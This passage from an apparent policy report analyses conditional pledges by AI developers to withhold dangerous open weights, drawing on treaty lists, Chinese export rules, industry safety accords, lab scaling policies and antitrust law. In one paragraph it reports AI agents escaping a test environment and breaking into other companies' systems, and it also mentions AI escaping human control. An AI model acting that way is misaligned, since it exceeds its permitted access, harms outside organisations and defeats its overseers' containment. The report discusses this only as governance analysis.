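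The drafters could combine the methods by applying a criterion once, on a set date, and listing the resulting names in the Annex, as the test-ban negotiators did with their reactor lists. This keeps newcomers from acquiring vetoes and gives the names a neutral description, but it doesn't make the choice neutral, because the drafters can try several criteria and dates until the result suits them, as the exclusion of Iraq from Annex 2 showed. For a developers' pledge, a sensible version might name every company that, on a date shortly before signature, had a model within twelve months of the frontier in agreed tests of dangerous capability, although the list would start to go out of date from then on.

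### How company lists age

The test ban's list of states has lasted thirty years with little trouble over who the names refer to, but a list of companies would not last nearly as long. Suppose each of ten listed companies has a 10 per cent chance per year of losing its importance through a merger, a failure or a change of strategy. If ten approvals took 18 months, the chance that all ten companies would still matter at the end is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent.

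A listed company can abruptly stop competing at the frontier, as Inflection AI did. It joined an international set of safety commitments in May 2024, two months after Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff. If those commitments had depended on a named-party list that included Inflection, it could have stopped them from taking effect for the companies still at the frontier. Staff who leave a listed company can also start an unlisted one. Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025.

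A merger can make it unclear which company a named-party list refers to. Elon Musk's AI company xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so a list that named xAI would need a rule on whether SpaceX had inherited its veto, its obligations or both.

The specimen clause has a worse gap, because it forbids only members to publish. J could join and then transfer a model to a subsidiary that had never signed, or sell it to a buyer that was free to publish it. If J went bankrupt, its weights might be among its most valuable assets, and the official selling them would owe a duty to J's creditors, not to A.

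China's draft export rules contain a useful model for closing this gap. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), a notice from the commerce ministry, requires a company to register an export when it transfers a listed technology abroad, when it licenses the technology to foreign users, or when the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity. A pledge could similarly treat any transfer of dangerous weights to an outsider as publication, unless the recipient had first accepted the same obligations. It could also bind every company that a member controls.

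Such drafting does not help when a company changes its mind about openness. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its director of product, Li Zixuan, has explained that the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model in early 2025 persuaded Z.ai's leaders to publish. Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed, and Chinese media described an argument inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue from paid access. Webster reports that Alibaba then offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own interface, but returned to publishing its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8.

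A criterion based on current practice would have omitted Alibaba on a day when its best model was closed. The one-third test depends on what a developer would do if it stayed out of the pledge, and Alibaba's own managers may not know what the company would do.

### The Seoul signatories as a trial list

The commitments that Inflection joined are a rough test of how well a list of companies holds up over time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks from their models and to explain how they would stay below those thresholds. The sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Suppose those sixteen had been listed in the annex to a pledge on open releases.

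| Open-weight developer in 2026 | On the list of May 2024? |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | No |
| DeepSeek | No |
| Moonshot | No |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu |
| MiniMax | No, but it joined later |
| Nvidia | No, but it joined later |
| Mistral | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | No, it did not exist |

The list would have missed three of the four Chinese developers whose models Hedlin names among the leading open-weight ones. It would have included the fourth at a time when its best model was closed. Once all sixteen had approved, the pledge would have bound them but left Moonshot free to publish Kimi K3. Samsung, Naver and Inflection could each have blocked the pledge by not approving it, though none of them was likely to publish a model that the others needed to worry about.

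The comparison is a little unfair, because the sixteen developers volunteered and nobody chose them for this purpose. A careful drafter in 2024 could have added Alibaba and perhaps DeepSeek, since both already published model weights. Moonshot would have been much harder to foresee, because its main product was then a closed chatbot. Two years later, it had the open model that most alarmed its American competitors.

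### What the open developers intend

Moonshot's record suggests that it will publish its best models quickly but accepts some responsibility for what they can do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the new model as its most capable open-weight one. Moonshot reduced the model's hacking skills, which some customers would have valued, without waiting for its rivals. However, that decision does not show that it would withhold a model altogether.

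Graylin, who visited Chinese developers in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek intends to keep releasing open-weight models. He describes the company as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation that depends on its status as a national champion. DeepSeek may therefore lose less revenue than J by withholding a model, but more reputation. DeepSeek's December policy on dangerous weights allows it to publish most of its models.

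Z.ai depends on openness to reach foreign customers. Li said Americans would not accept a Chinese company's closed interface, so Z.ai had to publish its models to enter the market. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported in October that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model had become downloadable. Of the real companies, Z.ai may be the most like J. Alibaba is less like J because it has a large cloud business that can earn money from closed models.

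ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its Doubao models closed, so its absence would weaken a pledge only slightly for now, however capable those models are.

The developers' attitude to safety may matter as much as their business models. Graylin found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. He also thought proposals about AI systems escaping human control would make little progress in China, while cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks might do better. For these companies to consider a pledge, its release line would probably have to concern misuse.

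### The letter defending open weights

Most of the American companies stated a position in July 2026 on a different question, whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of distillation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes a letter written in response, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI at first abstained and then signed.

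Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 companies and other organisations as signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic and the main Chinese developers did not sign. The signers accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find faults one company would miss, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure.

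The signers oppose restrictions by one government, which would bind American companies or their customers while developers elsewhere went on publishing, so their signatures should not be counted as refusals of a conditional pledge. They complain, for example, that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". A national ban would restrain an American developer while J published, and a pledge with a complete list avoids that outcome. Someone who opposes the ban for competitive reasons therefore has a reason to prefer the pledge.

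The signers' other arguments are less compatible with a pledge. A company that believes defenders need open models as strong as the attackers' would object to withholding them even if every rival did the same. Many of the signers, such as DoorDash and Pinterest, are customers that presumably want cheap models whoever makes them. They would have no vote on a developers' pledge, but they might well pressure the developers voting on it.

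The letter is therefore weak evidence of what Google, OpenAI or Meta would do. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the employees' petition on slowing AI development, which appeared days after the two late signatures. Their signatures do not commit their employers, but opposition to a ban and support for some restraint evidently exist in the same companies.

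Anthropic's refusal to sign is equally weak evidence that it would join a pledge. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but disputed that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse a model. He proposed restricting chip sales to China, deterring industrial-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

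The testing proposal selects models by a criterion and exempts weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. It names no companies and gives none a veto. Anthropic could support it with or without signing a pledge among companies. Under the one-third test, Anthropic's decision on the pledge hardly matters for entry into force, because it keeps its weights private.

### Beijing's part in the decision

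Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are all subject to the Chinese government, which could overrule any of them. In July 2026 it seemed to be considering two opposite policies. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* summarises a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Officials had not made a decision, and any limits might apply only to future models. On 17 July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

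Some observers took Xi's line as a settled commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, noting that the same speech said AI should remain secure and controllable and ended with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. He thinks Beijing has accepted the risks of the models published so far but has not decided how to balance openness and security in future. Beijing may also think it has time, because American developers are likely to run into any new danger first. Graylin adds that the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, which could mean that the restrictions under discussion were narrow or that the laboratory heads had not been told about them.

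Chinese legal scholars had meanwhile proposed a middle course. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers could publish basic models after filing with a regulator. Frontier models would undergo a security assessment and be subject to export controls, and models that affect national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone synthesise components of a biological or chemical weapon. This is close to the release line in the specimen clause, except that the state would enforce it.

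The October draft went beyond the July talks but was gentler on open weights than they had suggested. It covers 23 AI technologies and excludes technology already public through open release. Companies have had to register exports of the covered technologies since 16 October, and the public could comment until 15 November. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces answers in which the ministry promised near-automatic licences for companies that open-source their AI technology. The ministry proposed to prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and to restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. According to the CCTV-linked account, the rules would also ban exports of models trained on what the state classes as "core data". The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to publish their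 models and license them abroad.

So Beijing has kept open release legal while giving itself a way to stop it. The four developers' decisions about a pledge are therefore far from independent, since one government's objection could keep all four out. Talks between governments could matter more than talks between the companies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions that China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, with a channel for reporting incidents.

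### A list with only Chinese names

For dangers that take years to defend against, the one-third test in late 2026 suggests naming Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and Thinking Machines might also qualify, depending on how far their best open models are from the frontier. For dangers that take a year to defend against, the list might be empty, in which case the willing developers could start at once.

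The four developers that most clearly belong on the list are all Chinese, while the companies most likely to ask for the pledge are American and mostly keep their models closed. Such a list would have the same fault as Britain's list of eight states, which India complained had singled it out. Moonshot's managers or the Chinese government could reasonably see it as a demand that Chinese companies give up their main advantage while their competitors give up nothing.

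A neutral criterion, such as having a model in the global top ten on a set date, would add Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to the list. That would look fairer but create three unnecessary vetoes. If each were 95 per cent likely to approve, requiring all three approvals would reduce the chance of entry into force by about 14 per cent. The three developers could remove that risk by depositing their approvals on the day they signed and giving up the right to withdraw them while the others decided.

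## Company pledges that take effect only if rivals join

In March 2012 the American clothing company PVH, which owns Tommy Hilfiger and Calvin Klein, signed a contract ahead of its competitors with unions and labour rights groups on fire safety in Bangladeshi clothing factories. According to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Agreement opens Bangladeshi factories to safety inspection program* (2012), the contract would take effect only when three more major buyers had signed.

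### A safety agreement two brands short

Accidents in Bangladeshi clothing factories had killed more than 330 workers since 2000. The clothing company PVH agreed to open its suppliers to independent inspectors, publish the results and pay prices that would let factories afford repairs. The Worker Rights Consortium's *WRC on PVH's Bangladesh Fire Safety Agreement* (2012) describes the agreement as a legally binding contract, but adds that the programme could not start until more brands joined. PVH was in the same position as a developer that has approved the specimen pledge while others have not.

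The condition had a practical reason. Tchibo, a German retailer that signed in September 2012, later explained that no company alone could vouch for the safety of its suppliers' buildings.

According to the International Labor Rights Forum's *ILRF Hails Landmark Bangladesh Fire and Building Safety Agreement*, the condition required at least three other "well-known international brand owners" to join. It didn't name any brands, so no single brand could block it by refusing to join.

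The agreement stalled anyway. According to Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), Gap had helped to write the text during 2011 but announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme. Tchibo's signature brought the total to two of the four signatures needed. The signatories asked other companies to join for the next seven months, but none did, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 112 workers in November. Wal-Mart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros made a separate proposal, which the two campaign groups call vague. The groups had negotiated the original agreement, so they may be judging its competitor harshly.

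A veto can't explain this delay, because any two large brands could have ended it. Each could wait for others to act first, much as the students in Gerber's experiment did when three of the four members were enough.

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. The unions issued a revised text, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, on 5 May and asked companies to endorse it by 15 May. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost forty companies followed within days. By early July, 67 companies had signed the Accord.

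Gap and Wal-Mart had not signed on the day of the deadline, according to The Independent's *Bangladesh factory collapse*. If the Accord had named either company as a required signatory, it could not have taken effect without that company, however many other brands signed.

The early signatories also obtained changes to the terms. The unions dropped a duty to move orders from a non-compliant factory to another in Bangladesh, and in return the companies accepted a five-year programme instead of a two-year one. J could ask for a similar trade. This would do less harm than raising the release line, because the other side gets something in return.

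PVH may have signed partly for the credit, since its agreement became public on the day that ABC News was due to broadcast an investigation of the fires. But PVH later signed the Accord too, at first as the only American company, and said it would contribute up to $2.5 million, according to CNNMoney's *H&M, Tommy sign Bangladesh factory safety pact* (2013). This suggests that it had intended to honor the earlier agreement.

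Fourteen months passed between PVH's signature and the Accord. Nobody can know whether an earlier start would have saved lives at Tazreen or Rana Plaza, because inspectors would have visited only the suppliers of participating brands. A successor to the Accord took effect in November 2023, and International Accord's *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement* counts 102 signatory brands.

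### Carmakers that started before their rivals

European carmakers had a similar worry about competitors in 1998, since Japanese and Korean companies sold cars in the same market and had not pledged to cut their cars' carbon dioxide emissions. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, still pledged to cut the average emissions of its members' new cars in the European Union to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. Its members started at once but reserved the right to reopen the deal.

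ACEA dealt with this by stating in its commitment the assumption that other manufacturers "will be committed to equivalent" efforts for their European sales. The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) reproduces the text. The assumption was weaker than an entry-into-force condition, and the Commission welcomed that ACEA had not made its commitment conditional on agreements with the others. If the assumption failed, ACEA and the Commission would review the target together. The Commission said it would agree to a review only after both sides had exhausted every other way of keeping the target.

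The Japanese and Korean associations soon accepted the same figure, with one more year to reach it, according to EU Monitor. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission said it intended to obtain equivalent efforts from manufacturers outside ACEA, and to propose legislation if ACEA missed its target through its own fault. The Commission also saw no problem with the ACEA commitment under competition law, according to CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules*.

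The rival carmakers joined, but the commitment still failed. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) puts the European makers' average at 152.3 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008. The Japanese and Korean makers came much closer to the target in 2009, at 142.6 and 141.8 grams, partly because the financial crisis had changed what people bought. The European Union turned to binding limits.

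One weakness may have been that no single company had to reach 140 grams, because the target was an average across all of ACEA's members. The Commission's official reports were also not to mention individual companies' results. A pledge on model weights could not use an average, because the caution of nine developers would not undo the harm from a tenth developer's dangerous release.

PVH's pledge did not bind it until enough rivals had joined, whereas the carmakers were committed from the start but could ask to be released. AI developers have made conditional statements of both kinds, nearly all about safeguards or the pace of development.

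### "If other developers also did so"

The best-known pledge of this kind comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and they describe systems that would let developers check that others had stopped. If such systems existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

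This statement is a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour, not a promise. It names no companies and does not specify how close to the frontier a developer must be to count. Favaro and Clark accept that a credible pause would also need defined triggers, conditions for lifting it and an adjudicator.

Even if every frontier developer adopted the same sentence, it would not give any of them a reason to pause first. Suppose developers A to J each say they would pause if the other nine did. All ten statements are true if everyone pauses, but also if no one does. The specimen clause avoids this problem because each developer approves a text in advance and the obligations begin for all of them on the same day.

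Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause under certain conditions. His answer and Anthropic's are compatible because both are conditional, but for the same reason they do not amount to an agreement.

Favaro and Clark also explain why Anthropic doesn't stop on its own. They argue that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a coordinated pause because it would mainly change which company was in front. Without coordination, a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up.

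OpenAI's experience the following month is a partial counterexample. After its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into two other companies' systems, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. A developer can therefore pause alone for some time to fix its own fault. Pausing to let the rest of society prepare differs because the company bears the burden while the benefit goes mostly to others.

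### Anthropic's written commitments about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. An appendix to version 3.4, in force since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

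The first commitment applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can. The third applies if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

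The first two commitments leave a wide gap between them. If one rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, neither promise of delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks evidence that everyone is careful. Suppose three rivals are close, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of convincing Anthropic that it has contained the risk. The second commitment then applies with a probability of 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. In the other 66 per cent of cases, Anthropic has promised no delay, though it says it would strongly consider one.

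The second commitment therefore works much like a complete list without the names. A single careless competitor can keep it from applying, and any company that becomes capable enough gains the same power. Anthropic decides which companies count and whether their arguments are good enough, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

Earlier versions of the policy looked less conditional. GovAI, a research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026, because it had come to think that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI's initial reaction was rather negative, but it notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. About five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

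Critics and defenders disagree about whether the old promise was unconditional. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay in favour of the change, one reader quoted a line about delaying development "if needed" from an earlier text on such policies. The reader thought it would be odd to interpret those words as allowing an exception when other groups were not delaying, but accepted another reader's point that the earlier text had also discussed escape clauses.

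The essay, by someone who had pushed for the change, defends it on the grounds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The essay also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

The defence is right about the text, but the concession matters more for anyone drafting a pledge. If a company may revise its promise whenever its rivals fall short, the promise is already conditional, and the company alone judges whether the condition is met. People who overlook this will rely on the promise too much. An entry-into-force condition at least makes clear from the start that nobody is bound yet.

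### When a rival's carelessness loosens the rules

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, describes a condition that works in the opposite direction. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements." It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI has since described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

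Like the carmakers' commitment, OpenAI's requirements apply from the start and can be reopened in response to a rival's conduct. But OpenAI makes that decision alone, whereas the carmakers could not change their target without the Commission.

An open release of a dangerous model would be an obvious case for using the clause, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. One release by J could therefore cause harm through J's own model and also give OpenAI a reason to relax its requirements. If several developers had similar clauses, they might all relax their requirements at the same time. OpenAI's tests for using the clause limit this effect and are fairly strict as written, but no outsider has to agree that OpenAI has passed them.

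### A petition without a trigger

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition of July 2026, contains no condition of either kind. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not agree to slow anything themselves. Willison later put their number at 1,324.

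According to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the text. OpenAI added that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee, suggested that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, which amounts to a named list of two states. Another signatory, Geoff Penington, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems.

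Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, complained that the petition played down the danger. He said "emerging risks" could refer either to AI models that break into other companies' systems or to machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but defended it because it let people sign even if they disagreed about the danger.

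That defence works for a petition, which only has to show support. Ambiguity would be much more harmful in a pledge, because J could agree to a vague limit on releases and later publish a model that the others thought the pledge ruled out.

### A quota at every laboratory

A proposal for individual researchers, made public in May 2026, comes closest to a named-party list. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for an agreed number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier laboratory made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The seven laboratories on the provisional list were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

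Under this rule the staff of each company have a veto, whatever its management thinks. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching its quota, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 21 per cent. The proposal's website would publish the number of pledges at each organisation but not the organisations' names. This would protect employees, but readers could not see which laboratory was holding up the rest, as they could with a named list.

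The petition can serve as a rough test of such quotas. By one count on the evening it appeared, 546 of its signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google or Google DeepMind. A quota of 200 at each of the three would have fallen one signature short. Only Anthropic would have met a quota of 5 per cent of staff. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Signing the petition carried little risk, whereas employees who walk out could lose their jobs, and some foreign employees in the United States could also lose their visas. The effect of a walkout is also uncertain. One reader of the proposal replied that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case the laboratories could continue without many of their researchers. The proposer was looking for somebody else to run it.

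The table compares these statements with the specimen clause.

| Statement | Whose conduct matters | Who judges | Does it bind? | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen clause | Ten named developers | The depositary, by counting approvals | Yes, after the tenth approval | No date set |
| Anthropic's essay | Developers at or near the frontier | Left open | No | Left open |
| Anthropic's policy | All competitors with or near a highly capable model | Anthropic | No, it is voluntary | When the lead, or the evidence about rivals, is gone |
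| OpenAI's framework | Any frontier developer that releases an unsafe system | OpenAI | No, OpenAI can revise it | Requirements may loosen after a rival's release |
| Pacing the Frontier | The US government | Nobody | No | Does not apply |
| Researchers' proposal | Staff at seven named laboratories | Whoever runs the website | Only as a personal promise | After the agreed months |

### Why withholding weights differs from pausing

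Favaro and Clark point out that a pause is hard to verify because a company can conceal a training run far more easily than a state can conceal missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continues could take the lead. Anthropic's expectation therefore depends on verification systems that do not yet exist.

By contrast, if J publishes a model's weights online, its rivals will know within hours. They would still need agreed tests to show that the model was above the release line, and they might miss a private transfer or a theft. But the main obstacle in the essay, the difficulty of checking on rivals, is much smaller here, so a developer that would pause if it could check has less reason to hesitate over a pledge on weights.

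Frontier developers are all training new models, so a pause requires somebody to stop. A pledge to withhold weights may not require any change, because if the ten developers set the release line above every model published so far, none of them has crossed it. Each could announce today that it will withhold the weights of any model above the line for as long as the other nine do, and all ten pledges would take effect immediately. This would avoid the mutual waiting that undermines conditional promises to pause, at least until one of the ten had a model above the line and wanted to publish it.

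The disadvantage is that nobody can undo a release. Suppose J breaks a pause and the other nine notice after two months. J has gained two months, but the others can resume work, and that prospect may deter J from cheating. If J instead releases a dangerous model, the others can end their own restraint, but this doesn't restore the safety they have lost.

It also would not punish J much. Closed developers could publish equivalent models and take some of J's users, but they would be giving away products they sell, so J has little reason to believe they would do it.

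Clauses that respond to a rival's conduct, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, work better for safeguards than for publishing weights, because a company can tighten a safeguard again when its rivals improve. Once a rival has published weights, any response comes after the damage. A pledge on weights therefore has to stop J before it publishes, so it matters whether J's approval is a contract that a court would enforce in time.

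## Whether competitors may lawfully sign, and what governments could do instead

A court will not normally enforce a contract that breaks competition (antitrust) law. J's approval would therefore bind J only if ten competitors may lawfully promise one another to withhold a product.

In the United States the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few types, ordinarily including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead thinks a court could view a joint pause in AI development this way, since competitors would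 be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

If a court viewed the pledge on weights the same way, the ten developers could not defend it with evidence about biological weapons, however strong the evidence was.

### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so a defendant could not win by arguing that competition in its own industry was too dangerous.

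Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because it could cause catastrophic harm, mostly to people who never dealt with the developers. But an unsafe bridge also kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer. A better distinction may be that the engineers banned price competition on every project, simple or complicated, whereas the specimen clause covers only models that exceed the release line in agreed tests. The ten developers would still compete on price and quality.

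A developer's lawyers might advise against signing even if they expected to win an antitrust case. Felstead points out that the developer would face years of litigation, damages of three times the proven loss, class actions by customers, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. This caution may already affect much milder cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on the US agencies' policy, cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated only each other's publicly released models. Antitrust worries may be one reason they left out unreleased ones.

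### Whether withholding weights restricts output

Felstead's article is about pausing development, and no court appears to have ruled on a pledge that covers only model weights. How the law would apply to such a pledge therefore has to be inferred.

The pledge restricts less than a pause would. All ten developers could keep training models, selling access to them and publishing anything below the release line, so people might use AI as much as before. But downloadable weights are a separate product, because a customer who has them can run the model privately, adapt it and choose among competing hosts. Felstead describes output restrictions as including limits on a product's availability, so a limit on releasing weights would seem to count as one.

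The Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* may be a closer precedent than the engineers' case. A group of dentists went on treating patients but agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who wanted them to check claims. The Court did not treat the agreement as illegal per se, but it needed only a brief analysis to condemn it, because the dentists had jointly withheld something customers wanted. It also rejected their argument that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for care patients needed. By analogy, a court might not treat the ten developers' agreement as illegal per se but still find it unlawful.

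The pledge would look worse because most of the ten keep their weights private anyway, so a plaintiff could describe it as an arrangement by closed developers to remove competitors whose models are free. Paying J to join would strengthen that accusation, because even a payment that only covered J's loss would be money from competitors for keeping a product off the market. Courts have been very suspicious of such payments, for example when makers of branded drugs paid makers of cheaper copies to delay launching them.

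### The list as evidence

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to withhold its weights runs little risk, even if its rivals do the same. DeepSeek's policy is therefore safe under Section 1. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that competitors who behave alike have agreed to do so. The specimen clause would give them written proof, because the Annex would name the parties and the depositary would record when each one approved.

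Replacing the contract with ten public announcements, each conditional on the other nine, might not remove the legal risk. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose terms on its cheaper rivals, and each letter named all eight as recipients. Nobody showed that the distributors had discussed the request with one another. The Supreme Court still upheld a finding of conspiracy, partly because each distributor knew that the others had received the same request and that complying would risk losing business unless nearly all of them did so. A named-party list gives each developer the same knowledge.

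A pledge that has not entered into force may still violate Section 1, because an agreement can be unlawful before anyone acts on it. If A kept a model's weights private while waiting for J to approve the pledge, a plaintiff could cite the pledge as evidence that A had not decided alone.

Separate policies avoid most of this risk but lack the assurance the list was meant to provide. Suppose A thinks each of the other nine is 90 per cent likely to hold back, whichever method they use. The chance that all nine do so is 39 per cent. In the ten-developer example, unconditional restraint is then worth 0.16 to A, and signing the pledge with the list is worth 0.77. A would prefer the separate policy if it expected legal trouble to reduce the pledge's value by more than about 0.61.

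### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. Prohibited agreements are automatically void. An agreement is exempt from the prohibition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

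In 1999 the European Commission applied this exception to washing machine makers with more than 90 per cent of European sales, who had agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings for buyers, so this precedent for jointly withholding a harmful product is more encouraging than the American ones. The ten developers would still have to show that the danger was real and that separate policies could not deal with it. They might also find the authorities sceptical. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, Europe's top enforcer thinks competition between AI companies reduces the danger.

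### Separate contracts with a common auditor

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer should stop certain work whenever one of its models fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would pause work on similar models, and all would resume only when the danger had been analysed and adequate precautions were in place. The paper describes four versions of this scheme, which differ in who makes a promise to whom.

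| Version | Who is committed, and to whom | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody; each developer responds to public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | All developers to one another, in one contract | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer to the same auditor, in separate contracts | More defensible, but it still works like a joint restraint |
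| Required pausing | Each developer to the state, under a statute | Largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising. The auditor would test every participant's frontier models, tell the other developers when a model failed, and decide when work could resume. The scheme restricts open release more than the specimen clause, because participants would keep the weights of all their frontier models private.

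They suggest a variation in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes pausing a condition of membership. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The condition would not apply to Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, the four developers that most clearly belong on a list.

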